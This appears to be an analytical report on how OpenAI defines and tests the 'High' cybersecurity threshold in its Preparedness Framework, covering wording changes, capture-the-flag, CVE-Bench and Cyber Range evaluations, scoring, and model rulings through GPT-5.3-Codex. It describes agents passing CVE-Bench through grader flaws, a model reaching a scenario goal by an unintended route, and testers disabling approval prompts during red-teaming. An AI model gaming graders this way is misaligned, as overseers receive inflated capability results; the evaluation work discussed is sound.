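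The supervised intruder would have stayed at Medium in 2023, because it needs a person and uses no high-value exploit. There is now a good case for rating it High, provided that a model that waits for approval still counts as "automating". The wait is often just a setting that can be turned off. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it switched off the program's approval requests and restarted the model when it gave up or asked for hints. An attacker could do the same. Needing a person limits the attacker only if the attack goes wrong without expert judgment, because then each intrusion still takes an expert's time and the bottleneck remains.

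The new wording has the opposite effect on the plan follower. The 2023 operations route explicitly covered a model that is given a plan. The same model probably falls short of the 2025 routes, because OpenAI expects models to plan in its Cyber Range. Under the bottleneck test, the result depends on how many plans the attacker needs. If one expert could write a single plan for a common brand of office network and use it against 500 companies, the model would have removed the shortage of people to carry out the attacks. But if every company needed a new plan, the attacker would still be limited by a shortage of people to write them.

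Neither definition is stricter in every case, but the new one probably lowered the bar, because models like the supervised intruder are likely to appear first. Coding tools already work for long stretches and stop for approval, and breaking into an ordinary company is easier than breaking into an up-to-date phone. A model like the exploit builder is less likely, because one that could take over such a phone without help would probably also be good at finding easier flaws cheaply, which would make it High under the 2025 wording too. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without having tested it against a hardened target in the Cyber Range, which fits this expectation.

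The argument is weaker if OpenAI still requires all three skills listed in its system card. The supervised intruder could then fall short of High because it lacked advanced exploits, and the bar might be about as high as it was in 2023.

### What commentators concluded

Few commentators addressed the cyber wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, did so in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and called the thresholds "essentially unchanged". That is a fair description of the gist, since both versions cover finding exploits and carrying out whole attacks. But his summary of the new High threshold omits phrases that determine whether the bar rose or fell, including "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant". He also wrote that OpenAI had strengthened the biological and chemical thresholds. He asked why it measured AI self-improvement from 2024, when a 2021 baseline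 would have put its models close to High already, but he did not ask about the missing date in the cybersecurity threshold.

Mowshowitz also repeated an earlier concern that High in cybersecurity was set too high. He had made the same complaint about the Critical thresholds and High in model autonomy in the summary of *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his commentary on the beta. His concern is compatible with the view that the new wording is easier to meet, because a lowered threshold can still be too high.

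Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch blog, was more worried about the cyber thresholds than about the others, and found High vague. He also criticised OpenAI's requirement that safeguards on a High model "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because the same words would suit any dangerous level of ability. Neither criticism is about whether the new wording raised or lowered the bar.

Fortune (2025) reported that the update divided safety and security experts, but they disagreed mostly about matters other than the bar. Supporters praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to newer threats such as models that copy themselves. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, objected to the loss of tests on fine-tuned models. That loss affects the bar indirectly. Version 2 mentions extra training in hacking only as an example of what OpenAI might do before releasing a model's weights,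 the files that let anyone run and alter it, so a model that would reach High only after such training could now get a lower rating.

Academic work on version 2 was scarce as well. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found that four earlier studies had covered only the beta, and that a fifth had included version 2 shortly before publication. They graded how strongly version 2 directs OpenAI's decision-makers towards each action, on a scale from "allow" to "demand". They concluded that it requests tests for a small minority of AI risks, demands none, and allows the chief executive to override SAG. They counted cyberattacks among the risks OpenAI tests for, but did not analyse the wording of High.

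Coggins and colleagues argue that by dropping the Medium level, OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium abilities without extra safeguards, and they recommend a lower threshold for action. But OpenAI could already release Medium models under the beta. The argument also assumes that every model once rated Medium now falls below High, which is doubtful in cybersecurity. The supervised intruder would have been Medium in 2023 but is probably High under the 2025 wording, so OpenAI would now need safeguards before releasing it.

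## How does OpenAI test whether a model has reached High?

OpenAI runs three hacking tests on a model and compares each result with a preset score. A model that misses any of these scores does not count as High. If a model reaches all three, SAG and OpenAI's leadership decide whether it is High. No model reached all three before GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

### From past attacks to three tests

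OpenAI introduced the scheme in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published in November with a new coding model. It based the scheme on the three skills it had found in past severe attacks: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. OpenAI did not name the attacks, so outsiders cannot check the analysis.

OpenAI then matched a test to each skill. Professional capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can find and exploit flaws, a set of simulated networks called Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out an attack end to end, and a collection of real flaws called CVE-Bench tests consistency. All three tests are older than the scheme. At first, in its tables of November and December 2025, OpenAI listed Cyber Range alongside the capture-the-flag challenges, under finding and exploiting flaws. It did not list Cyber Range under end-to-end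 operations until February 2026.

None of the tests measures a bottleneck, so OpenAI still has to judge whether a model that passes them would let attackers carry out more attacks.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system they have deliberately made vulnerable. Contestants prove they have broken in by producing the flag. In OpenAI's challenges, the model has to attack a web application, take a program apart to see how it works, find an input that seizes control of a running program, or break encryption. The challenges are all publicly available, and an expert on OpenAI's staff sorted them by difficulty. Since November 2025 the company has reported results only for the professional level, where a solution has to link at least two steps and can't come straight from a textbook.

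The model gets a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. It might find a password in code that a website exposes, then use a second flaw to read the file that contains the flag.

OpenAI acknowledges that these challenges test isolated skills along a path set in advance. A real attacker may also have to write convincing phishing emails, disguise the intrusion and react when defenders notice it. Contestants also often publish their solutions to public challenges, so a model may have seen some of them in training. OpenAI did not include this weakness in its list of limits.

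### CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench contains 40 real flaws in open-source web applications. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) took them from a US government database, keeping only those rated critical on a standard severity scale. They set up a working copy of each vulnerable application in a sealed-off environment, which took 5 to 24 hours per flaw. An AI agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator, changing the database or making the site stop responding. A program checks the result.

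One task uses a WordPress plug-in for online courses. Some of the plug-in's functions do not check whether a visitor has permission to use them, so an attacker who finds the right address can delete records without logging in.

Testers can give the agent a short description of the flaw (the "one-day" setting) or make it find the flaw unaided (the "zero-day" setting). In March 2025 the best agents that Zhu and colleagues tested exploited 13% of the flaws when given a description and five attempts at each. With no description and one attempt, the figure was 8%, according to a table of published results in *CyberEvolver* (2026). OpenAI uses the harder zero-day setting and withholds the application's source code, so the model has to probe the site from outside. It runs only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the other six to its own systems.

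OpenAI's security experts consider these flaws "relatively straightforward", so CVE-Bench measures how reliably a model does fairly easy work. OpenAI also acknowledges that the benchmark covers only web applications.

The version OpenAI uses also has known grading errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes two. The first affected attacks in which the intruder makes a database pause and learns from the delay. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if it never ran. This inflated results by 32.5%. The second error let agents reach a forbidden server by a shortcut, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included fixes, but OpenAI was still reporting results from version 1.0 in December 2025 and did not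 say whether it had repaired its own copy. If it hadn't, its models probably looked more capable than they were, which would make OpenAI more likely to declare High too early than too late.

### Cyber Range

In Cyber Range, OpenAI's own test, the model has to plan an attack, exploit weaknesses of the kind found in real networks, and link the steps together. In the Online Retailer scenario, the model explores the network, gains extra privileges through an insecure service, attacks a database, moves to another computer and collects data. In Printer Queue, it has to find a secret in a failed print job and use it to reach the next machine.

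OpenAI introduced the test in April 2025 with two scenarios. It had five by August and eleven by December.

This is the most realistic of the three tests, but OpenAI lists two limits. The networks are tidier than real ones, which makes the best route easier to find. In 2025 they also did not represent a hardened target, which would have defences and monitoring that could interrupt the model if it were discovered. A model could therefore pass every scenario without showing that it could attack the "reasonably hardened targets" in the definition of High.

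### How many attempts count

A model gets more chances on some tests than on others. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each CTF challenge and reports pass@12, the chance that 12 attempts include at least one success. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI reports pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed. In December 2025, it based this figure on three runs.

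If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so it has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. With 16 attempts, that chance rises to about 81%. In general, a model that succeeds with probability *p* has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt (CVE-Bench) | At least one success in 12 (CTF) | At least one success in 16 (Cyber Range) |
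|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 22% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

OpenAI does not know *p*, so it has to estimate pass@12 from the 16 attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low a result. The paper's method is to calculate the chance that 12 attempts picked at random from the 16 would include a success. One success in 16 then gives a score of 75%, and two give 95%. OpenAI's scoring may be more generous, since it says it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If that means the best 12 of the 16, a single success gives a score of 100%.

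Counting a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds makes sense for finding exploits, because an attacker who needs one working exploit can let a model fail 15 times in private and use the sixteenth result. But this scoring cannot distinguish a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds nine times in ten, as the last two rows show. That difference matters in a live attack, where every failed attempt costs money and may set off an alarm. OpenAI gives both reasons for measuring consistency with single attempts.

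The single-attempt score is still an imperfect measure of consistency. A model that lacks the skill to exploit seven of the 34 flaws but always exploits the other 27 scores 79%. An unreliable model that exploits each flaw in 79% of attempts gets the same score. OpenAI would have to publish results for each task to show which kind of model it had.

### The unpublished pass marks

OpenAI has not published the score a model needs on any of the three tests. It said in the November card that it compared CTF results with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework", but the framework contains no test scores. In the same card, OpenAI did publish an indicative threshold for a biology test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures. That threshold was 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for human hackers.

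OpenAI's rulings give some clues about the pass marks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on the CTF test and did not pass, so that mark was higher than 76%. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench and did not pass, while OpenAI later said that GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 90% on CVE-Bench, had passed all three tests. If the CVE-Bench mark stayed the same, it lies between 87% and 90%. With 34 tasks and three runs of each, that gap is about three attempts out of 102.

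Without the numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the pass marks before it saw the results, or whether it has moved them since.

### Should passing every test be enough?

Passing OpenAI's tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be classed as High. Failing a hacking test can be enough to show that a model has not reached the threshold. If a model passes every test, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) still has to consider whether it has reached High.

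Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this when the November card came out. He argued that OpenAI should treat a model as at least High if it excels at every test, and that if the company disagrees, it needs harder tests. He thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already done well enough that OpenAI had to do one or the other.

OpenAI has a good reason not to treat the tests as proof that a model has reached High. None of them has a properly defended target, so even perfect results would not show whether a model could break into one. But this also supports Mowshowitz's demand for harder tests. As long as OpenAI's own tests can only rule High out, no result would oblige the company to declare a model High. In practice, OpenAI later did roughly what he wanted when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after the model had passed all three tests.

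Testing can also wrongly rule out High if the testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* says its CTF results are probably lower bounds, because better supporting software or prompting could raise them substantially.

### Ratings under the 2023 wording

OpenAI's models were far from High under the 2023 wording. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, Low in cybersecurity based on CTF challenges. It also rated o1, its first full model trained to reason at length before answering, Low. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) reports that o1, given 12 attempts at each challenge, solved 46% at high-school level and 13% at both college and professional level. OpenAI concluded that o1 did not advance real-world exploitation enough even for a Medium rating.

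In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* again gave a cybersecurity rating of Low, this time to a smaller model. A month later, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) gave a rating of Medium to a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

OpenAI published Version 2 in April 2025 and first applied it to o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI said SAG found both models below High in all three Tracked Categories.

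In August, OpenAI was about to release the weights of gpt-oss, which would let anyone retrain it, so OpenAI first tested whether an attacker could train the model past the threshold. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss on CTF challenges to make it as good at hacking as they could. Across their tests in biology and cybersecurity, the retrained model still did worse than o3, which was below High.

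OpenAI kept using the same kind of test after it changed the wording of the threshold. It used capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges to judge whether o1 had reached Medium, and a year later it used them to help judge whether its Codex models had reached High. The percentages are not directly comparable because OpenAI replaced old and trivial challenges in July 2025.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI reported that scores on CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI judged every model in this table to be below High.

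| Model | CTF | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August) | 27% | Not given | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | 76% | 80% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December) | Below the pass mark | 69% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December) | Above 76% | 87% | 8 of 11 |

OpenAI credited much of the November jump to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Hacking tools produce long logs that fill the window quickly. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten windows per task, so some of its gain came from being able to work longer on each one.

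Irregular, the outside tester, found no improvement over GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. This may be because Irregular had access to the software for compaction, the feature behind much of the model's improvement on other tests, but too little time to experiment with it. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and saw no sign that it could automate either of the two routes to High. Because Irregular had not made full use of compaction, its results were weak evidence about the model's limits.

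SAG reviewed all the evidence and recommended against a High rating. OpenAI's main stated reason was the CVE-Bench result. OpenAI wrote that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", was incompatible with large-scale attacks. Taken literally, that would rule out a High rating for any model that scores below 100%.

SAG also advised OpenAI's leadership to use harder tests, invest in safeguards faster, and take more care that outside testers bring out a model's full ability. It suggested exploring whether OpenAI should assess cyber harm in ways other than the framework's two routes.

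OpenAI did not say what other ways SAG had in mind, but a case from the following month shows what the two routes can miss. *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the security engineer Andrew MacPherson used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding tools to study React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model found nothing when he only asked it to analyse the code. He then led it through the usual steps, such as setting up a test site and sending it many malformed inputs. Within a week they found previously unknown flaws, which he reported to React's developers.

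An expert had to guide the model, so this was not the automated discovery that the definition describes. But an attacker could get the same help from the model. None of OpenAI's three tests measures this help, because none includes a human attacker. To measure it, OpenAI would have to compare what experts achieve with and without the model.

### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card of 11 December 2025 included the broader description of High, with the words "meaningfully assist". That wording sounds like a response to SAG's fourth suggestion, though OpenAI did not link the two. The tests stayed the same, and the wording did not appear a week later in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covered GPT-5.2-Codex.

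GPT-5.2-Codex had the best CTF score up to then. It had probably passed that test, because OpenAI no longer said that the CTF result fell short, and GPT-5.3-Codex later passed with an equal score. SAG and OpenAI's leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High because it was not consistent enough, again citing CVE-Bench.

On the Cyber Range, GPT-5.2-Codex passed fewer scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although OpenAI called the newer model the most capable in cybersecurity that it had released. One of its eight passes was also debatable, because it solved the Leaked Token scenario by a route the designers had not intended. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had done something similar in November, but OpenAI marked that result "partial" because the model had exploited a misconfiguration, according to a footnote in the PDF of the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*. In December, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Codex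 a full pass. Mowshowitz had argued in November that such shortcuts should count, which seems right for a test of hacking, since real intruders also use whatever mistakes they find.

The pass rate also depends heavily on which scenarios OpenAI includes. When it added four more in February 2026, including two about getting past defences, both older Codex models failed all four. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's pass rate fell from 82% to 60%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 73% to 53%.

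Irregular's findings gave more support to the ruling. On its medium and hard challenges, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 80% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, 79% at attacking networks and 49% at avoiding detection. But it solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test in which a model has to plan a long attack, choose between paths and recover from errors. Irregular wrote that the model had the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them over a long operation.

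Irregular also reported costs, which OpenAI did not do for its own tests. Finding and exploiting a flaw cost an average of $5.90 per success, and attacking a network cost $32.80 per success. Irregular thought that, at those prices, the model could "reduce bottlenecks" in research on well-defined flaws. That is an argument for High under the general test in the 2025 definition, even though the model could not complete a whole attack. OpenAI did not discuss this argument in its ruling.

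The failure on CyScenarioBench may partly reflect how Irregular ran the test. Irregular said at the time that the model might do better with other supporting software. Its later *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, about a Chinese model that also solved no scenarios, credits GPT-5.2 with stronger end-to-end results on the same test. The comparison is with the general model, not the Codex version, but OpenAI had ruled the general model below High as well.

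## What did OpenAI announce in December 2025?

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity. This was an assumption about future models, and OpenAI did not rate any model High. It released GPT-5.2 the next day and GPT-5.2-Codex a week after that, and found both to be below High. In the 10 December post, OpenAI also described High in words that match neither version of the Preparedness Framework, and several news outlets repeated that description.

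### An assumption, not a rating

The only evidence OpenAI gave was the jump in its models' capture-the-flag scores between August and November. It expected later models to continue the trend.

The announcement fits a rule in version 2. If a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI starts work on safeguards before it has formally decided whether the model has crossed it. Teaching a model to refuse hacking requests, building monitoring systems and vetting trusted users can take months, but the final tests come shortly before release. If OpenAI waited for the formal decision, it might have to hold back a finished model while it built the safeguards.

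OpenAI did not cite the rule in the post, and its assumption was broader. The rule applies to a particular model that looks likely to cross a threshold, whereas OpenAI assumed that every new model "could" do so. But the assumption did not trigger the duties that come with a High rating, so OpenAI could still release a model it judged to be below the threshold without showing that its safeguards met the High standard.

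It is unclear what "evaluating as though" changed, because Version 2 already required tests before every major release and OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the same three tests as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The planning had more visible results. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2-Codex, it said it had added safeguards to both the model and the product because the model was better at hacking.

In February 2026, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. This is close in meaning to December's "could reach", but only the February statement brought the High safeguards into force. By then, OpenAI had a model that had passed all three tests.

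### All models or coding models?

OpenAI's assumption applied to all its new models, not only coding models. Its launch post for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, repeated the sentence almost word for word, including the phrase "each new model".

OpenAI's evidence, however, came mostly from coding models. In the launch post, the company described three sharp jumps on one of its main hacking tests, one each with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said the general-purpose GPT-5.2 was only about as capable in cybersecurity as the coding model released in November.

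Taken literally, "each new model" would include distilled models, which are small models that OpenAI trains to imitate larger ones. Under version 2, a distilled model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures if the larger model was below High. OpenAI probably meant only its most advanced models, since those were the ones it said it was training to refuse requests for clear cyber abuse.

### A third description of High

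In the post, OpenAI said a model would count as High if it could produce "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". A model would also count if it could "meaningfully assist" people carrying out stealthy and complex intrusions into companies or industrial sites, where the goal was to cause real-world effects. OpenAI did not mention removing bottlenecks or automating attacks.

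| Part of the description | December 2023 | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on the exploit route | Proof of concept | Discovery and exploitation | Working exploit |
| Kind of exploit or flaw | High-value | Operationally relevant | Zero-day and remote |
| Targets on the exploit route | Hardened | None named | Well-defended |
| Model's part in an operation | Carries out the whole attack, given a plan | Automates the whole attack | Meaningfully assists |
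| Targets of an operation | Hardened | Reasonably hardened | Enterprise or industrial |

The exploit half is close to the 2023 definition, and in some ways stricter than both earlier versions. A remote exploit works over a network and doesn't require the attacker to already have access to the victim's computer. Suppose a model finds a new flaw in backup software that lets anyone logged in to a server take full control of that server. The flaw would be very useful to intruders who had stolen an ordinary employee's password, so it seems "operationally relevant" under version 2. But it would not count under the December description, because the exploit is not remote.

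This half also resembles version 2's definition of Critical, which mentions "functional zero-day exploits" in hardened systems. Critical is still much harder to reach, because the model must find flaws of every severity in many critical systems without human help.

The operations half of the definition sets stricter requirements for the attack but much looser ones for the model's role in it. For example, a model might help five professional intruders disguise their traffic and understand the control equipment while they spend months inside a power company's network, hoping to switch off a substation. That plausibly counts as meaningful assistance with a complex, stealthy industrial intrusion, even though the model doesn't automate the attack. In 2023, OpenAI would probably have rated the model Medium, because it put help with "remaining undetected" at that level if the help made operators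 fast enough.

OpenAI did not say how much help is meaningful. Version 2's High threshold for biology also refers to "meaningful" assistance, but it specifies who receives the assistance (people with a basic technical background) and what to compare it with (the tools of 2021). The December description of cybersecurity specifies neither, so an assessor could not tell from it whether saving a skilled intruder two hours a day counts as meaningful help.

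### Paraphrase or change of standard?

OpenAI presented the new description as an explanation of the existing threshold, introducing it with "By this, we mean", and did not amend the framework. The GPT-5.2 system card gives the version 2 definition and then the new description, joined by the word "Concretely".

The system card is still the best evidence for a change of standard, because OpenAI uses such cards to report its ratings. OpenAI wrote in the card that a model "qualifies as High if" it can do either of the two things. Read literally, this means a model that provides meaningful assistance qualifies even if it automates nothing.

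On that reading, GPT-5.2 would have been a difficult case. The card reports that Irregular measured average success rates of 100% on its network attack challenges and 73% on its challenges in avoiding detection. Each success on a network attack challenge cost $3.70 on average. These were separate exercises, far simpler than a months-long intrusion, but the results suggest that the model could be somewhat useful to intruders. OpenAI didn't discuss whether that would amount to meaningful assistance, and its own tests couldn't have settled the question because they leave out human attackers.

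But OpenAI's next system cards, for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, used only the version 2 wording, so the December wording was probably a loose paraphrase rather than a new standard. It still misled readers on an important point, because anyone relying on it would expect OpenAI to rate a model High for helping skilled intruders. OpenAI never explained how it would detect such a model.

### How the news reports changed the message

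Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* changed OpenAI's "could" to "likely", although the article also quoted the original sentence. "Likely" overstated the post but was a fair summary of OpenAI's November forecast. Axios noted that OpenAI had not said when the first High model would arrive or what type of model it would be. MSSP Alert, a news site for security service providers, mistook the danger level for a goal, reporting that OpenAI was "pushing to ensure" that it could reach High.

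Other outlets changed the description of High. Reuters' *OpenAI warns new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* (2025) turned it into a list of things the coming models might do. It also left out "meaningfully" and "stealthy", so the second half covered any help with a complex intrusion. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) exaggerated the first half by replacing "well-defended" systems with "even the best-defended systems".

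TechInformed attributed the December description to the Preparedness Framework, which does not contain it. Axios omitted the description and explained only that High was the second-highest level. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* drew on version 2 and explained High in terms of automation. Readers of different outlets could therefore get different ideas of what OpenAI was preparing for.

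### The measures and the earlier notice on biology

OpenAI said it would soon give vetted defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities, and would set up a Frontier Risk Council of security practitioners to advise it. It also planned to offer some open-source projects free use of Aardvark, an AI agent that scans code for flaws and proposes fixes. OpenAI conceded that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

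The announcement resembled one that OpenAI had made about biology six months before. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected that upcoming models "will reach" High, a firmer forecast than the December post's "could". The biology forecast came true in July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High in biology, as Axios noted. In cybersecurity, OpenAI released two models below High before it first applied the level, eight weeks after the December post.

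In the biology notice, OpenAI also promised not to release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and said that the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed its approach. In December it neither repeated the promise nor mentioned the board, but this did not change its duties under version 2.

For ambiguous requests about biology, OpenAI planned to "err on the side of caution" with the general public, giving broad explanations but withholding step-by-step detail. For those about cybersecurity, it wanted its models to stay "maximally helpful" for legitimate defence and education. This difference makes sense because an engineer checking her own company's network often needs the same instructions as an intruder. Far fewer people have a legitimate use for detailed instructions on handling dangerous viruses, so withholding them presumably does less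 harm.

### How serious was the danger in December?

Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the "forcing function" behind the warning was the models' ability to work for long periods. This ability makes it easier to carry out brute-force attacks, which try a huge number of possibilities until one works. But he added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". An attack that defenders catch easily is not stealthy and does not defeat a well-defended system, so it would not meet either half of OpenAI's description. His remarks suggest that OpenAI was worried mainly about future models, and that its existing models were still some way short of that description.

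Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told SC Media that it was important "to not overhype the threats". He had seen criminals and state hackers use AI more, but organisations following best security practices could handle everything he had seen. Such organisations are roughly what version 2 calls "reasonably hardened targets". If Liska was right, attackers were not yet using AI to do what the operations route describes. However, he was talking about attacks seen so far, and OpenAI's warning was about models it had not yet released.

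According to the same article, OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported in November that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to automate an espionage campaign targeting 30 organisations. So a tool already on sale had arguably given meaningful help with intrusions into company networks. Models of that generation might already have met OpenAI's December description, which is another reason to doubt that OpenAI intended it as a literal test.

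Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security company ThreatAware, was more alarmed than Liska. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* that with models able to develop such exploits or assist such intrusions, the barrier for criminals "has been dramatically lowered". OpenAI had not said it had such a model. Abbott's practical advice, that the best defence was still to get the basics right, was nevertheless close to Liska's view.

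### From "the near future" to "soon"

OpenAI had made a public forecast about High before the December post. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published on 18 November, it said it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". The next day, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) said the company was already preparing for High, although it had not seen a meaningful increase in large-scale abuse. The December post was more cautious about whether models would cross the threshold, but it gave more information about OpenAI's preparations.

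When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December, it repeated the November forecast unchanged. It also opened an invitation-only pilot of the promised access programme for defenders.

Later that month, OpenAI was looking for a new Head of Preparedness. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had a "strong foundation" for measuring capabilities but now needed a "more nuanced understanding" of how people could abuse them (Fortune, 2025).

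Altman made a firmer forecast on 23 January 2026, in a post on X quoted in VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was "going to reach the Cybersecurity High level" soon and had been preparing for it. He said the company would start with product restrictions, such as trying to block people who asked its coding models to rob a bank, and would later put more effort into helping people fix flaws. He argued that the world needed to adopt such tools quickly to make software more secure, because there would soon be many very capable models.

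Altman began the same post by promising a month of Codex launches, starting the following week, but did not say which of them would reach High. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* connected the two statements and reported that the Codex updates would take the model to High. This proved correct when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex thirteen days after Altman's post and treated it as High.

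## Why was GPT-5.3-Codex the first model treated as High?

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the pass mark on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. When OpenAI released it on 5 February 2026, the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. It treated the model as High anyway because it could no longer rule that out.

### What a full pass proves

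OpenAI treats passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. A model that fails any of them is not High, but a model below the threshold could still pass all three.

The tests could not establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High, so OpenAI added a precautionary rule to treat a model that might be High the same as one that is. OpenAI wrote that the model met each canary threshold and that the company "therefore" could not rule High out. By that reasoning, OpenAI will treat any model that passes all three tests as High, even though passing them does not prove that it is.

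Version 2 does not describe treating a model as High without a finding that it is High. It mentions a finding below the threshold only for models that missed their canary thresholds, so a model that reached them would get either a finding of High or a deep dive. The list of options is not exhaustive, and choosing another one does not break the framework. Still, the deep dive was the listed way to resolve doubt, and OpenAI did not report one in the system card, although outside testers did some of the same work. OpenAI also did not report SAG's opinion on whether the model was High, though it had reported SAG's opinion for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

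Zvi Mowshowitz, who had called for such a rule, praised the decision. "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High," he wrote in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

### "Hits" High

Sam Altman wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Goldman reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026). Goldman took this to mean that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm. In the system card, however, OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model had the abilities that define High.

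The two statements are compatible if Altman meant only that the model had received the rating, but most readers would take "hits" to mean that OpenAI had tested for the ability and found it. OpenAI later described the rating in terms closer to Altman's. In August 2026, it said that it had "assessed" earlier models at High, without mentioning that it had treated at least two of them that way as a precaution. Whether a rating is precautionary or based on a measured ability does not affect which safeguards a model needs, but it matters to anyone who uses the rating as evidence of what AI can do.

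### The results

The table compares GPT-5.3-Codex with two models that OpenAI had judged below High in December. The first three rows show OpenAI's tests and the others show Irregular's.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Below the pass mark | Above 76% | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | 69% | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range scenarios passed | 7 of the 11 it attempted | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
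| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench challenges solved | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI saw "no material change" in peak performance on the capture-the-flag challenges, so the case for treating GPT-5.3-Codex differently from GPT-5.2-Codex depends on the other two tests.

### Three attempts out of 102

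Formally, the decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High depended on CVE-Bench, because inconsistent results on that test had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 92 of the 102 attempts, compared with 89 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

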